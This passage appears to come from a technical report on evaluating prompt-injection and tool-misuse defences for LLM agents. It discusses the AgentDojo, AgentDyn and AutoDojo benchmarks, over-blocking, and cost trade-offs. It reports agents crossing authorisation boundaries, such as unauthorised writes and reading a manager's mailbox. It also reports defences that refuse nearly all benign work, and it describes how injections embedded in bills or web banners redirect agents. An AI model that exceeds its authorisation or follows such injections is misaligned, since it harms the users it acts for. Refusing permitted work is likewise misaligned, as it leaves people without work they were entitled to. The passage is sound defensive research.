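These cases differ in how much of the decision the user leaves to outside content. AutoDojo's developers sorted user tasks by hand into three kinds on this basis. The counts below are for the three AgentDojo environments they used (banking, Slack and travel).

| Kind of task | What the request settles | Example | User tasks | Attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
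| Fully specified | The action and all its details | Change my address to the one given here | 17 | 127 |
| Parameters left open | The action, but not every detail | Pay the bill in a named file | 36 | 238 |
| Action left open | Neither | Do everything on my to-do list | 4 | 24 |

With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, AgentDojo's static attack succeeded in 43.3% of fully specified cases, 63.9% of those with parameters left open and 87.5% of those with the action left open. The next table gives the ASR on the same model under attacks generated by AutoDojo, which a later section describes. The table includes three defences that this report has not yet described. DataFilter is a fine-tuned model that deletes injected instructions from tool results. DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls in advance and checks each call against the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument comes from untrusted content.

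| Defence | Fully specified | Parameters left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

The three filters helped least on tasks where the user had left the action open. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE show no such pattern. AutoDojo explains this for Progent and DRIFT by noting that they permit only tools that read data on many of these tasks. That restriction stops the attacker's payment but may also block the legitimate items on the to-do list, so a low ASR needs to be reported with benign utility on the same kind of task.

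The differences between kinds of task are large, but they rest on little data. Only four tasks leave the action open, so ROPE's 8.3% represents two successful attacks. The 66.7% quoted earlier for banking tasks of this kind represents six of nine cases, all from one task. The kinds are also unevenly spread across environments. Travel has 13 of the 17 fully specified tasks and none that leave the action open, so some of the apparent effect of delegation could be a difference between environments.

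Banking, on the other hand, has all three kinds of task and shows the same ordering, as do two of AgentDyn's three environments. The third, a set of everyday errands, does not show it, and attacks on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded there in more than 66% of cases for every kind of task. The AutoDojo paper suggests this may be because the agent read similar amounts of untrusted content whatever the user had asked for.

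How much a user delegates determines what outside text may legitimately do. If the user types a new address in full, nothing in a file should affect the address the agent enters. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the file can legitimately supply values. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a list, the file can legitimately supply instructions. The same line asking for a transfer could be an attack in the first case and a genuine task in the third, so a filter that receives only that line cannot distinguish the two. Labelling the line correctly requires knowing what the user requested and who wrote the line.

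### Agent-Sentry and the limits of the user's prompt

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence around this idea of authorisation. It aims to block "action" calls (those with effects outside the agent) that the current user prompt did not authorise, while letting the agent complete legitimate tasks. It excludes three kinds of case: attacks that change only the agent's written answer, such as a misleading summary, because there is no action call to block; jailbreaks, which manipulate the model directly instead of through content it retrieves; and ambiguous prompts, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices. These exclusions make the claim clearer, but people do write ambiguous requests, so a bank would still need a separate test for them.

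Agent-Sentry learns from an agent's earlier legitimate runs. For each argument, it records the source and whether the agent copied, derived or generated the value. The agent reports this information, so the defence checks some of it against the source text. A classifier then uses the sequence of calls and the sources of their arguments to allow the call, block it or mark it as ambiguous. A second check allows an ambiguous call if its sensitive values are familiar from earlier runs and come from trusted sources. A language model judges the remaining calls by comparing them with the user's prompt. In the main configuration, only 3.1% of decisions reached this model.

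An example from Agent-Sentry shows why a list of approved values is not enough. In AgentDojo's office tasks, some users ask the agent to email a contact named Lily. In another task, the user only asks it to delete a calendar event, but an injection tells it to email Lily. Putting her address on the list allows the attack, while leaving it off breaks the legitimate tasks. Agent-Sentry blocks the injected email because the user's prompt did not ask for one.

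The bill is a harder case. An unfamiliar account number from a bill goes to the judge, which allows it if it appears in the document's ordinary content and blocks it if it appears in a passage that contains instructions. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this will not reliably stop a fake invoice that looks real.

Sequeira and colleagues also criticise AgentDojo and AgentDyn because, in their view, every prompt leaves the sensitive arguments entirely to untrusted content. AutoDojo's count of 17 fully specified tasks out of 57 suggests that "every" is too strong. They argue that a real user would often type at least one such detail, for example the payee's account number, and they built a larger benchmark with many such prompts. On it, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of benign runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. On the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, the same trained system allowed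 only 64.4% of benign runs and blocked 90.9% of attacks. They attribute the drop partly to the heavier delegation in those tasks and partly to unfamiliar sequences of calls.

The paper's headline figures for the original tasks are much better, with 95.1% of benign runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked, but they come from a rule-based version that the researchers tested on the same runs they fitted it to. On held-out runs, that version allowed 87.1% of benign runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks.

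In an attacked run, Sequeira and colleagues label a call malicious if it matches the attacker's goal and benign otherwise, so a payment of the wrong amount through the agent's own error would count as benign. Results based on these labels can support a claim about injection, but a claim about tool misuse needs labels that also cover the agent's mistakes.

### Misuse without an attacker

To test for such mistakes, a task needs something that could lead the agent to exceed its authorisation and a way to finish without doing so. If finishing required an unauthorised call, the test would measure whether the agent abandons the task rather than whether it respects limits.

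*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 tasks, each with a permitted route that takes some effort and a more attractive shortcut that the user has not authorised. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email can rely on the contact record it was given or search a manager's mailbox for extra material. Details in the tool results make the extra step seem natural, but the results contain no instructions, so this is not prompt injection. The shortcuts cross four types of boundary: the data the agent may read, the tools it may use, the objective it was given, and how long it should keep working.

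Two trial models each attempted every task four times. The researchers accepted a task automatically only if at least one of the eight runs made all the required calls and at least two took a shortcut. This selection makes the tasks informative, but the paper acknowledges that the results therefore do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

Models that completed more than 90% of tasks crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick crossed one least often, in 2.9% of runs, but it completed only 26.9% of tasks, so its low rate may largely reflect inactivity. Cao and colleagues therefore also report the share of runs that succeed without crossing any boundary. They observed at least one such run on 86% of the tasks they analysed, which suggests that crossing a boundary was usually avoidable. However, human auditors who checked 20 tasks found that the permitted route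 was feasible in only 70% of them.

Other 2026 evaluations also find that task success poorly predicts whether an agent stays in scope. On SABench, 15.2% of all runs included an unauthorised write. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the user's goal at similar rates (88.1% and 87.6%), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised writes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. *ScopeBench* (2026) runs security-testing tasks first without a stated scope, to measure ability, and then with one. Models of very similar ability differed significantly in how well they kept to the scope.

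The wording of the user's permission affects how often agents act out of scope. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on pairs of prompts that were identical except for a passage stating what the user had authorised. In one set of 76 pairs, removing that passage raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0% to 17.1%. The effect fell to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied the files, distractions and phrasing. Prompts that state the limits test whether an agent follows them, so testing whether it can infer them requires prompts that leave them out.

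The agent software around the model had a larger effect. Across 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Hypotheses about misuse therefore have to specify the agent software as well as the model.

Tempting tasks alone cannot test a defence, because one that blocks every extra call would pass them all. Each needs a matched task in which the same call is allowed. For the banking assistant, a pair might look like this:

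| | Tempting task | Matched task |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Pay December's bill | Pay December's bill and any earlier bill still unpaid |
| What the agent finds | December's bill, and a note that November's is unpaid | The same |
| Payment for December | In scope | In scope |
| Payment for November | Out of scope | In scope |

A defence has to take account of the request to pass both the matched task and the tempting task. A limit of one payment per session fails the matched task, and a rule that allows any payment to a known company fails the tempting task.

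*Beyond OAuth* (2026) uses a similar comparison to test PAUTH, a defence that derives permissions from the user's task. The benchmark includes vague and refined versions of AgentDojo requests. PAUTH should block calls that follow from the vague version and allow those that follow from the refined one. The researchers also replayed legitimate runs and then issued 634 deviating calls, such as ones with a changed amount or payee, an unrequested tool, or a skipped condition. This tests the defence without waiting for an agent to make a mistake, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would make one.

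### Labelling the calls

The tester should label calls before anyone runs the defence, since a labeller who has seen what it blocked may be tempted to agree with it. For each task, the tester lists the authorised writes, how many times each may occur, and the permitted sources for any value the user left open. Agents sometimes find a route that nobody foresaw. Labellers then have to judge the new calls after the run, and they should not be told whether the defence blocked them.

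Two people should label each call independently, using the four questions, the user's request and the operator's rules. The report should give their raw agreement and a measure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

```
κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)
    ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

Suppose two labellers each mark 80% of calls as in scope and agree on 90% of calls. Chance alone would produce agreement on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so κ is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Correcting for chance matters because most calls in a benign test are in scope, and two careless labellers who nearly always write "in scope" will nearly always agree.

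It also helps to report where the disagreements occur. When Qu and colleagues compared their automatic checks with human labels on 50 runs, κ was 0.73. The checks caught every violation in the human labels, but 24% of the runs they flagged were not violations. All of these false alarms came from one task category with a faulty check, which an overall figure would not have shown.

Some calls will remain ambiguous after discussion, including many that follow from requests like "pay the bill". The tester should put them in a separate class, with a scoring rule fixed in advance, because how they are handled can change a headline result. SABench sets no goal for ambiguous tasks, so every run on them automatically counts as achieving the user's goal. The share of goal-achieving runs that contained an unauthorised write was 12.8% with those tasks included and 4.1% without them.

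One reasonable rule is to count a clarifying question as the correct response to an ambiguous request, calculate the main false-block rate without ambiguous calls, and then recalculate it with all of them counted as in scope. Suppose a defence blocks 4 of 100 in-scope calls and 15 of 20 ambiguous ones. Its false-block rate is 4% without the ambiguous calls and 15.8% (19 of 120) with them. If the acceptable limit lies between those figures, whether the defence passes depends on how the ambiguous calls are labelled, and the tester needs clearer tasks or clearer operator rules before drawing a conclusion.

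## Why a defence that refuses everything is not a success

A defence that blocks every tool call has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, whatever the attacker writes and however many attempts the attacker gets. It even passes the positive control, because the attacks work on the undefended agent and stop working when the defence is on. Nobody would knowingly buy such a defence, but published evaluations include several that come close to it, and their ASRs are among the lowest. The argument against counting them as successes has four premises:

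1. The purpose of a defence is to make an agent safe to use.
2. An agent that makes no tool calls does none of the work that needs tools.
3. Switching the agent off has the same result and requires no defence.
4. An agent that is off has an ASR of zero.

An ASR of zero is therefore compatible with a defence that adds nothing, so it cannot show by itself that the defence works.

Without the first premise, a defence would only have to prevent harm. Switching the agent off would then be the best defence, and there would be no reason to test any other. A more reasonable objection is that some actions are so dangerous that an agent should refuse them by default. Whether it should depends on how bad the harm would be and how much is lost by refusing, which are compared in a calculation below.

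### Trivial policies

Some policies require no knowledge of attacks. In the table, A is the undefended agent's attack success rate (ASR), U is its benign utility, and W is its utility under attack.

| Policy | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack | False-block rate | Requests for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all calls | A | U | W | 0% | None |
| Refuse all calls | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | None |
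| Read-only tools | 0% for attacks that must change something | Only tasks that just read | Only tasks that just read | Share of in-scope calls that change something | None |
| Ask the user about every call | From 0% to A, depending on the user | Up to U | Depends on the user | 0% if the user approves every in-scope call | One per call |
| Block each task at random with probability p | (1 − p)A | (1 − p)U | (1 − p)W | p | None |

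Every defence in the table scores well on at least one measure. The read-only policy can score very well on a benchmark where most user tasks only look up information, but it can't complete tasks that require an action, such as paying a bill. It also doesn't prevent all data leaks, since a request to read a web page can carry information out. Asking the user about every tool call can score perfectly if the simulated user never makes a mistake, but a real user would have to answer 18 questions to complete AgentDojo's longest tasks.

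Random blocking is the most useful row for judging real defences. Suppose a policy stops each task before it starts with probability p, without looking at its content. A fraction 1 − p of the tasks goes ahead, and these are no more or less likely than the others to contain a successful attack or to end well. On average, therefore:

```
ASR with random blocking      =  (1 − p) × A
utility with random blocking  =  (1 − p) × U
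```

Blocking calls at random with probability p reduces utility and attack success rate (ASR) by the same factor. On a graph of utility against ASR, raising p from 0 to 1 therefore moves the agent along a straight line from its undefended position to zero on both axes, where it refuses everything. A defence that can distinguish out-of-scope calls from in-scope ones must do better than this line by keeping a larger share of the utility than of the successful attacks.

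In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, stopping half of all tasks at random would have cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 57.7% to about 29%, but it would also have cut benign utility from 69.0% to 34.5%. Repeating the user's request after each tool call gave a similar ASR, 27.8%, with 85.5% benign utility.

Blocking individual calls at random would stop long tasks most often, because each extra call is another one that might be blocked. A short attack could then succeed more often than the user's longer task.

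### Measured cases

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested guards for a small security model from Alias Robotics. The agent attempted each of 32 AgentDojo tasks once without an attack and twice with a fixed injection, giving 64 attacked runs per guard. Without a guard, 16 attacks succeeded. With a guard made of fixed text patterns (regular expressions), none succeeded, but the agent completed the task in only 18 of the 64 attacked runs, compared with 42 without a guard.

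Of the three guards that Mayoral-Vilches tried, the pattern guard had the lowest attack success rate, at zero. With another guard, in which the model itself judged the evidence and the proposed actions, two attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 22 of the 32 benign tasks, one fewer than it did unguarded. Most operators would prefer that guard to the pattern guard. The test also used only two kinds of attack, so the pattern guard's result is only weak evidence that it would stop injections with other wording.

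Defences against malicious users can fail in the opposite direction, by permitting too much. AgentHarm is a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, with a matching set of benign ones. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used it to test defences on Qwen3-Next. On English requests, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 classifier wrongly flagged only two benign prompts, but it lowered the score for harmful tasks by just 3.8%. A system prompt that asked the agent to act safely lowered the score for harmful tasks by 38.9% and the score for benign tasks by 5.7%, whereas random blocking would have lowered both by the same percentage.

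Refusal steering makes the trade-off between blocking unsafe tool calls and allowing benign ones adjustable. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from benign ones. Adding a multiple of that direction while the model runs pushes it towards refusing, and larger multiples have a stronger effect. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, the setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of benign calls. A gentler setting on Mistral-7B cut the unsafe-call rate from 27% to 17% without reducing benign tool use, so the method has some ability to tell the two apart. However, Gupta and colleagues found no setting that stopped nearly all unsafe calls without a large loss of benign calls or of coherent output.

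A model may have a low unsafe-call rate because it rarely calls tools, not because it has any defence. Command-R-7B made unsafe calls on 11% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the five models in the same experiments. But it also called tools the least, on only 11% of those requests, and every call was unsafe, the worst record per call of the five.

The most extreme result comes from AgentDyn, the benchmark of open-ended tasks. An injection detector reduced the attack success rate to 0.9% with GPT-4o, but the agent then completed none of the benign tasks, so in practice the detector was a refuse-everything policy. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reprints these figures from AgentDyn's developers.

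The next table compares some of these defences with random blocking, which would produce equal percentages in the two right-hand columns. For refusal steering, the columns refer to unsafe calls on harmful requests and tool calls on benign ones, measured at the strongest setting that kept the output coherent.

| Defence | Source | Attacks or unsafe calls remaining | Benign work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
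| Model as its own judge, AgentDojo | Mayoral-Vilches | 13% | 96% |
| Refusal steering, Qwen3-14B | Gupta and colleagues | 44% | 73% |
| Refusal steering, Gemma-3-27B | Gupta and colleagues | 33% | 18% |
| Progent, AgentDyn | Hempel and colleagues | 4% | 13% |
| Injection detector, AgentDyn | Hempel and colleagues | 2% | 0% |

Steering on Gemma and the detector on AgentDyn both did worse than a random policy that stopped as many attacks. Progent did better than random but still left the agent able to do only about an eighth of its benign work. Beating a random policy is therefore only a minimum requirement. It shows that a defence can tell attacks from benign work to some degree, but not that the agent remains useful enough.

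Chat models have the same problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, compared 11 defences against jailbreaks. On Gemma-2-9B, Self-Defend let through none of the unsafe prompts, but it fully refused more than half of a set of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Self-Paraphrase, which rewords the prompt, seldom refused harmless prompts, but it let through 21% of the unsafe ones, up from 11% with no defence.

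### Combined scores

A single score that rewards both blocking and permitting seems a natural remedy. Hempel and colleagues use net resilient performance (NRP), which they take from earlier work:

```
NRP = benign utility × (1 − ASR)
```

Refusing everything gives a benign utility of zero and so an NRP of zero. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) handles the problem in a similar way for AgentHarm, with the harmonic mean of the benign score and one minus the harm score, which is also zero if the agent does no benign work. Both formulas catch the extreme case. They are much less reliable for everything in between, as these AgentDojo results from Hempel and colleagues show:

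| Agent | Defence | ASR | Benign utility | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | CaMeL | 0.0% | 26.5% | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Spotlighting | 28.7% | 38.0% | 27.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 37.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 43.8 |

With Llama, CaMeL and spotlighting have almost the same NRP, although CaMeL stopped every attack and spotlighting let more than a quarter succeed. With GPT-4.1, the agent has a higher NRP with no defence than with CaMeL, even though the undefended agent carried out nearly half of the attackers' goals. Someone choosing a defence for a bank by NRP alone would therefore not use CaMeL.

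This happens because the formula implicitly sets how much a successful attack counts against a completed task. Multiplying it out gives benign utility minus benign utility × ASR. An operator would get that value if every task were attacked and each successful attack only cancelled the benefit of one completed task. Neither assumption fits a banking assistant, because most bills contain no injection and a fraudulent transfer can cost hundreds of times what the user gains by not paying the bill by hand.

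A vendor could raise its product's combined score by blocking tasks at random, regardless of their content. If each task is blocked with probability p, NRP is (1 − p)U × (1 − (1 − p)A), and when A is above 50%, a small p raises it. In the 2024 results, undefended GPT-4o has an NRP of 29.2, and blocking one task in six at random would raise that to 29.9. The harmonic mean of U and 1 − A would rise from 52.4 to 54.6.

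Separate thresholds do not allow this trade, and a developer can see from a failed threshold what to fix. Under the earlier example limits (an ASR of at most 5% and a loss of at most 5 points of benign utility), spotlighting on Llama and undefended GPT-4.1 both fail because of their ASR. CaMeL on GPT-4.1 fails because it lowers benign utility by 44.7 points. CaMeL on Llama meets both limits, since the undefended Llama agent completed only 29.8% of benign tasks.

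The thresholds can miss a defence that refuses everything if the undefended agent rarely completes its tasks. If the agent completes only 4% of them, refusing everything lowers the completion rate by 4 points, which is within a 5-point limit. A test therefore needs tasks that the undefended agent can usually complete, just as it needs attacks that usually work. Llama's 29.8% completion rate is uncomfortably low because the agent already fails most tasks, which leaves few for a defence to disrupt.

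When a defence fails on utility, it helps to know whether the agent refused the tasks or tried and failed. AgentHarm reports an overall score, in which a refused benign task counts as zero, and a separate score for the tasks the agent did not refuse. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, the gap between these scores suggested that refusals caused much of the loss. A developer could respond to refusals by loosening the defence's rules, but that would not help an agent that failed because it had lost information it needed.

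### When refusal is the right default

How much false blocks matter depends on how often attacks occur, how often they succeed, and how much damage a breach and a false block each do. This applies even to an agent that can empty a company's account or delete its backups, where one missed attack may seem worse than any number of bills left unpaid by false blocks.

Let a be the share of tasks that come under attack, L the loss from one successful attack and B the cost of stopping a task that the agent would have completed. U₀ is the undefended agent's benign utility, and U is its benign utility under the policy in question. If attacks are rare enough for benign utility to describe nearly all tasks, then:

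```
expected cost per task = a × ASR × L  +  (U₀ − U) × B
```

Switching the agent off makes both ASR and U zero, so its cost is U₀ × B. Comparing the two costs gives a simple rule. Not deploying the agent is cheaper than running it with a given defence when

```
a × ASR × L  >  U × B
```

Suppose the bill-payment assistant completes 84% of benign tasks without the defence and 79% with it, while the attack success rate falls from 40% to 5%. A successful attack costs $1,000, and a false block costs $2 for the few minutes the user spends paying the bill by hand. With these invented figures, whether the defence is worth using depends on how often attacks occur.

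| Share of tasks under attack | Cost per task, no defence | Cost per task, with defence | Cost per task, agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.04 | $0.11 | $1.68 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.40 | $0.15 | $1.68 |
| 1 in 20 | $20.00 | $2.60 | $1.68 |

The defended assistant is the cheapest choice when attacks hit between about one task in 3,500 and one in 32. If attacks are rarer than that, the defence costs more in lost work than it saves. When attacks hit one task in 20, even the defended assistant loses the bank more money than it is worth, so the bank should not deploy it.

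The objection is correct for some deployments. If a successful attack could cost $1 million instead of $1,000, the defended assistant would be worth running only if attackers reached fewer than about one task in 32,000. By this calculation, an operator who cannot put any ceiling on L has no case for deployment. In such cases, nobody should deploy the agent with this defence. That doesn't make a defence that refuses every call a success, because the operator could get the same protection by leaving the agent off.

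The calculation also applies to single actions, and it is usually better to use it that way. A bank could let the assistant pay ordinary bills but forbid any transfer over $1,000. That rule caps the loss from each transfer and puts larger ones out of scope, so stopping them does not count as a false block. The operator has to write such rules before the test, or a vendor could excuse any false block by declaring the call forbidden afterwards.

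All four quantities are uncertain, and the ASR is probably the most misleading because it depends on which attacks the tester happened to try. A cautious operator would repeat the calculation with a much higher ASR to see whether the decision changes.

Refusing every action a defence is unsure about can make an agent much less useful with little security benefit. KAIROS, a monitor outside the agent, releases an action if the values that steer it, such as a payee or a web address, come from trusted sources. It holds most doubtful actions while the agent continues, and a separate language model later decides whether to release them. Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refused every doubtful action. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, benign utility fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. The attack success rate (ASR) was 2.7% in the full version, and the strict version changed it by no more than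 the variation they would expect between runs.

That comparison used AgentDojo's standard attack. The deciding model reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to influence its decision. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 8.8% of AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded against the full version of KAIROS, all on tasks where the user had delegated authority to a document. The strict version might still be the right choice for an action with a very large L.

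### Over-blocking as a target for attackers

An attacker who cannot make the agent misbehave may still be able to use the defence to stop the agent's work. If a filter ends the task whenever it detects an injection, anyone who can edit a bill the agent has been asked to pay can block the payment. The attacker gets no money, but the user may owe a late fee, and an interruption in a hospital or warehouse could be much more serious.

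Mayoral-Vilches measured an effect of this kind in an offline test, in which the model produced one response and no tool calls ran. The user asked for three facts from a document that also contained an injection. Without a guard, a 30-billion-parameter model supplied the facts in 154 of 165 cases and requested extra tool calls in 11. With a guard that refused suspicious documents, it requested extra tool calls in three cases but supplied the facts in only 17. Refusing 8 of every 11 cases at random would also have reduced the cases with extra tool calls to about three, and the model would still have supplied the facts in about 42.

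On clean documents, the model completed 69 of 70 tasks both with and without the same guard. If extra tool calls count as successful attacks (a loose proxy, since some were harmless), the guard satisfies both parts of the joint hypothesis, with an ASR under 2% and no loss of benign utility. Yet an attacker could stop about nine in ten tasks by planting an injection.

In the same test, the unguarded Qwen3.5-4B model ignored every injection, requesting no extra tool calls, and supplied the facts in all 165 cases. With a guard added, it supplied them in 144, so the attacker could disrupt the work only because the guard was present.

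Where interruptions are costly, the joint hypothesis needs a third part that limits the loss of utility under attack:

```
utility under attack (undefended) − utility under attack (with defence)  ≤  ε
```

The limit ε is set in advance, like the other two. Researchers give little attention to attacks on availability, and Hempel and colleagues exclude them from their threat model. The frequency of attacks in the cost formula may also depend on the defence, since setting off a detector is probably easier than taking control of an agent.

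A defence loses less utility if it stops the harmful action without ending the task. When KAIROS refuses an action, it tells the agent that the rest of the user's request still stands. With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, utility under attack rose from 59.8% without the defence to 69.5% with it. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, however, it fell from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps in those tasks often depended on an action that KAIROS was still holding.

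## Benign tasks that reveal over-blocking

KAIROS raised utility under attack on AgentDojo and lowered it on AgentDyn. The two tests used different models, but they also used different tasks, and the choice of tasks can decide whether over-blocking shows up at all. Consider a defence that makes an agent ignore every instruction in a tool result. This costs the user something only when a task depends on such an instruction. If a share q of the tasks depends on one, and the undefended agent completes those tasks as often as the others, then

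```
loss of benign utility = q × benign utility (undefended)
```

If every instruction in the test data is malicious, q is zero and the crude defence gets the same utility score as a defence that can distinguish a shop's login prompt from an attack.

Tasks that never require a change of plan hide over-blocking in a similar way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to replan partway through. The bill payment is not one of them, because an agent can predict from the request alone that it will read the file and then send the money. A defence that failed all six would lose at most 6.2 points of benign utility. If undefended GPT-4o completes those six at its average rate of 69.0%, the expected loss is 4.3 points. With δ at 5 points, the defence would pass the permitting part of the joint hypothesis despite failing every task that requires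 replanning.

### AgentDyn

AgentDyn has 60 user tasks in three environments: shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life. Pairing them with 28 injected goals gives 560 attacked cases. Every user task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent encounters while working. The tasks average 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps across 1.4 applications in AgentDojo.

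The helpful instructions resemble everyday ones. A bank requires a one-time password before a large transfer, a collaborator has to click an invitation link, and GitHub rejects an upload until the user has downloaded someone else's changes. The environment also responds to the agent's actions. For example, filling in a web form can trigger an invoice by email.

Li and colleagues also changed where attackers can place injections. In AgentDojo, an injection can appear in the main text of a person's own website, which leaves it unclear whether the owner or an attacker wrote it. AgentDyn puts web injections in advertising banners, which outsiders can buy.

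The table gives results for two of the twelve models. The attack is AgentDojo's standard one.

| Defence | GPT-4o benign utility | GPT-4o utility under attack | GPT-4o ASR | Claude Sonnet 4.5 benign utility | Claude Sonnet 4.5 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 71.7% | 0.9% |
| User's request repeated | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% | 70.0% | 0.4% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% | 68.3% | 0.4% |
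| ProtectAI's detector | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% | 70.0% | 0.7% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% | 28.3% | 0.2% |

With GPT-4o, no defence in the table meets both example limits (an ASR of at most 5% and a loss of at most 5 points of benign utility). Six are strict enough to keep the ASR below 5%, but each loses at least 23 points of benign utility. The other three keep their benign utility but let more than a quarter of attacks succeed. DRIFT is the best of the six strict defences, leaving 2% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and 56% of the benign utility. The tool filter leaves 11% of those attacks and 16% of the benign utility, which is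 hardly better than blocking tasks at random.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every attack without any defence, so its ASRs are weak evidence of how well the defences work. The strict defences still stopped it from completing most of the benign tasks it could otherwise complete. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models on this widely used attack. Their handwritten adaptive attacks raised the undefended model's ASR only to 3.0%, and they acknowledge that AgentDyn's attacks are weak against the latest models.

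The tenth defence was Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3-70B that Meta fine-tuned to resist injection. It had 55.0% benign utility and an ASR of 9.0%, and Li and colleagues consider it a much better candidate for real use than the other defences. However, the undefended base model completed only 10.0% of benign tasks. Resistance to injection cannot explain this difference, because the benign tasks contain no injections. The fine-tuned model may be better at calling tools. The base model's weakness on benign tasks may also explain why its ASR was only 11.9%.

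Every AgentDyn task is difficult, so the benchmark's averages do not predict the loss on an operator's own mix of tasks. The tool filter on GPT-4o gained 4.1 points on AgentDojo and lost 45.0 on AgentDyn. By a rough calculation, its overall loss would pass 5 points once about 19% of tasks resembled AgentDyn's and the rest resembled AgentDojo's. An operator could estimate the share of AgentDyn-like tasks from a sample of real requests.

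Agents in the test often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues added a line to the system prompt telling them to finish without asking. This makes completion easier to measure, but asking is sometimes the right response. In one shopping scenario, a friend emails the user asking for a light bulb and supplies a username and password to pay with. An agent that pauses there is not obviously over-blocking, unless the user's request pointed to that email.

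### Why the strict defences fail

A small change to the bill payment shows the mechanisms. Suppose the bill is for $800, and the bank requires a one-time password for transfers above $500, as the bank in AgentDyn does. The task now has five steps:

1. The agent reads the bill.
2. It asks the bank to send $800.
3. The bank replies that it has emailed the user a password to confirm the transfer.
4. The agent opens the inbox and finds the password.
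5. It submits the password, and the bank sends the money.

CaMeL writes its plan before step 1, using only the user's request. The plan reads the file and sends the money. When the bank's reply arrives at step 3, the interpreter can store it as data, but the plan has no instruction to open the inbox and the reply cannot add one, so the program ends with the bill unpaid. The same restriction stops an injection from adding a call.

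CaMeL scored zero with all twelve models, which Li and colleagues attribute to its static plans. That doesn't prove CaMeL could never do such tasks, since a planner given the bank's rule could have included the inbox step. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each environment.

The tool filter fails at step 4. Before reading anything, the model chooses only the tools for reading files and sending money, because email seems irrelevant to paying a bill. It later understands the bank's reply but can't open the inbox.

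An injection classifier can fail at step 3. The bank's reply is external text that tells the reader to verify an account, as many attacks do. If the classifier flags it, the agent either stops or loses the reply. PromptGuard 2 seldom made this mistake on clean tasks. But when it detected an injection, it discarded the whole tool result, including the information the user needed, so its utility with GPT-4o fell from 60.0% to 20.8% under attack.

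Progent and DRIFT can adjust as the task proceeds. Progent updates its rules about which tools the agent may use, but the updates are often wrong when there are many tools. According to Li and colleagues, these errors accumulate until Progent blocks almost every useful tool. DRIFT has a validator that can approve departures from the original plan, so it keeps more utility than CaMeL, but it still relies heavily on that plan.

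### Benign text with attack-like words

A developer can catch some of a classifier's false alarms without running an agent. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) published a benign test set called NotInject along with the filter now known as PIGuard. To build the test set, they compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary text to find words that attackers overuse, such as "ignore". GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of the remaining words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three. A sentence of this kind might have a programmer ask whether it is safe to ignore a warning.

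| Classifier | Attacks caught | Ordinary benign text flagged | NotInject flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
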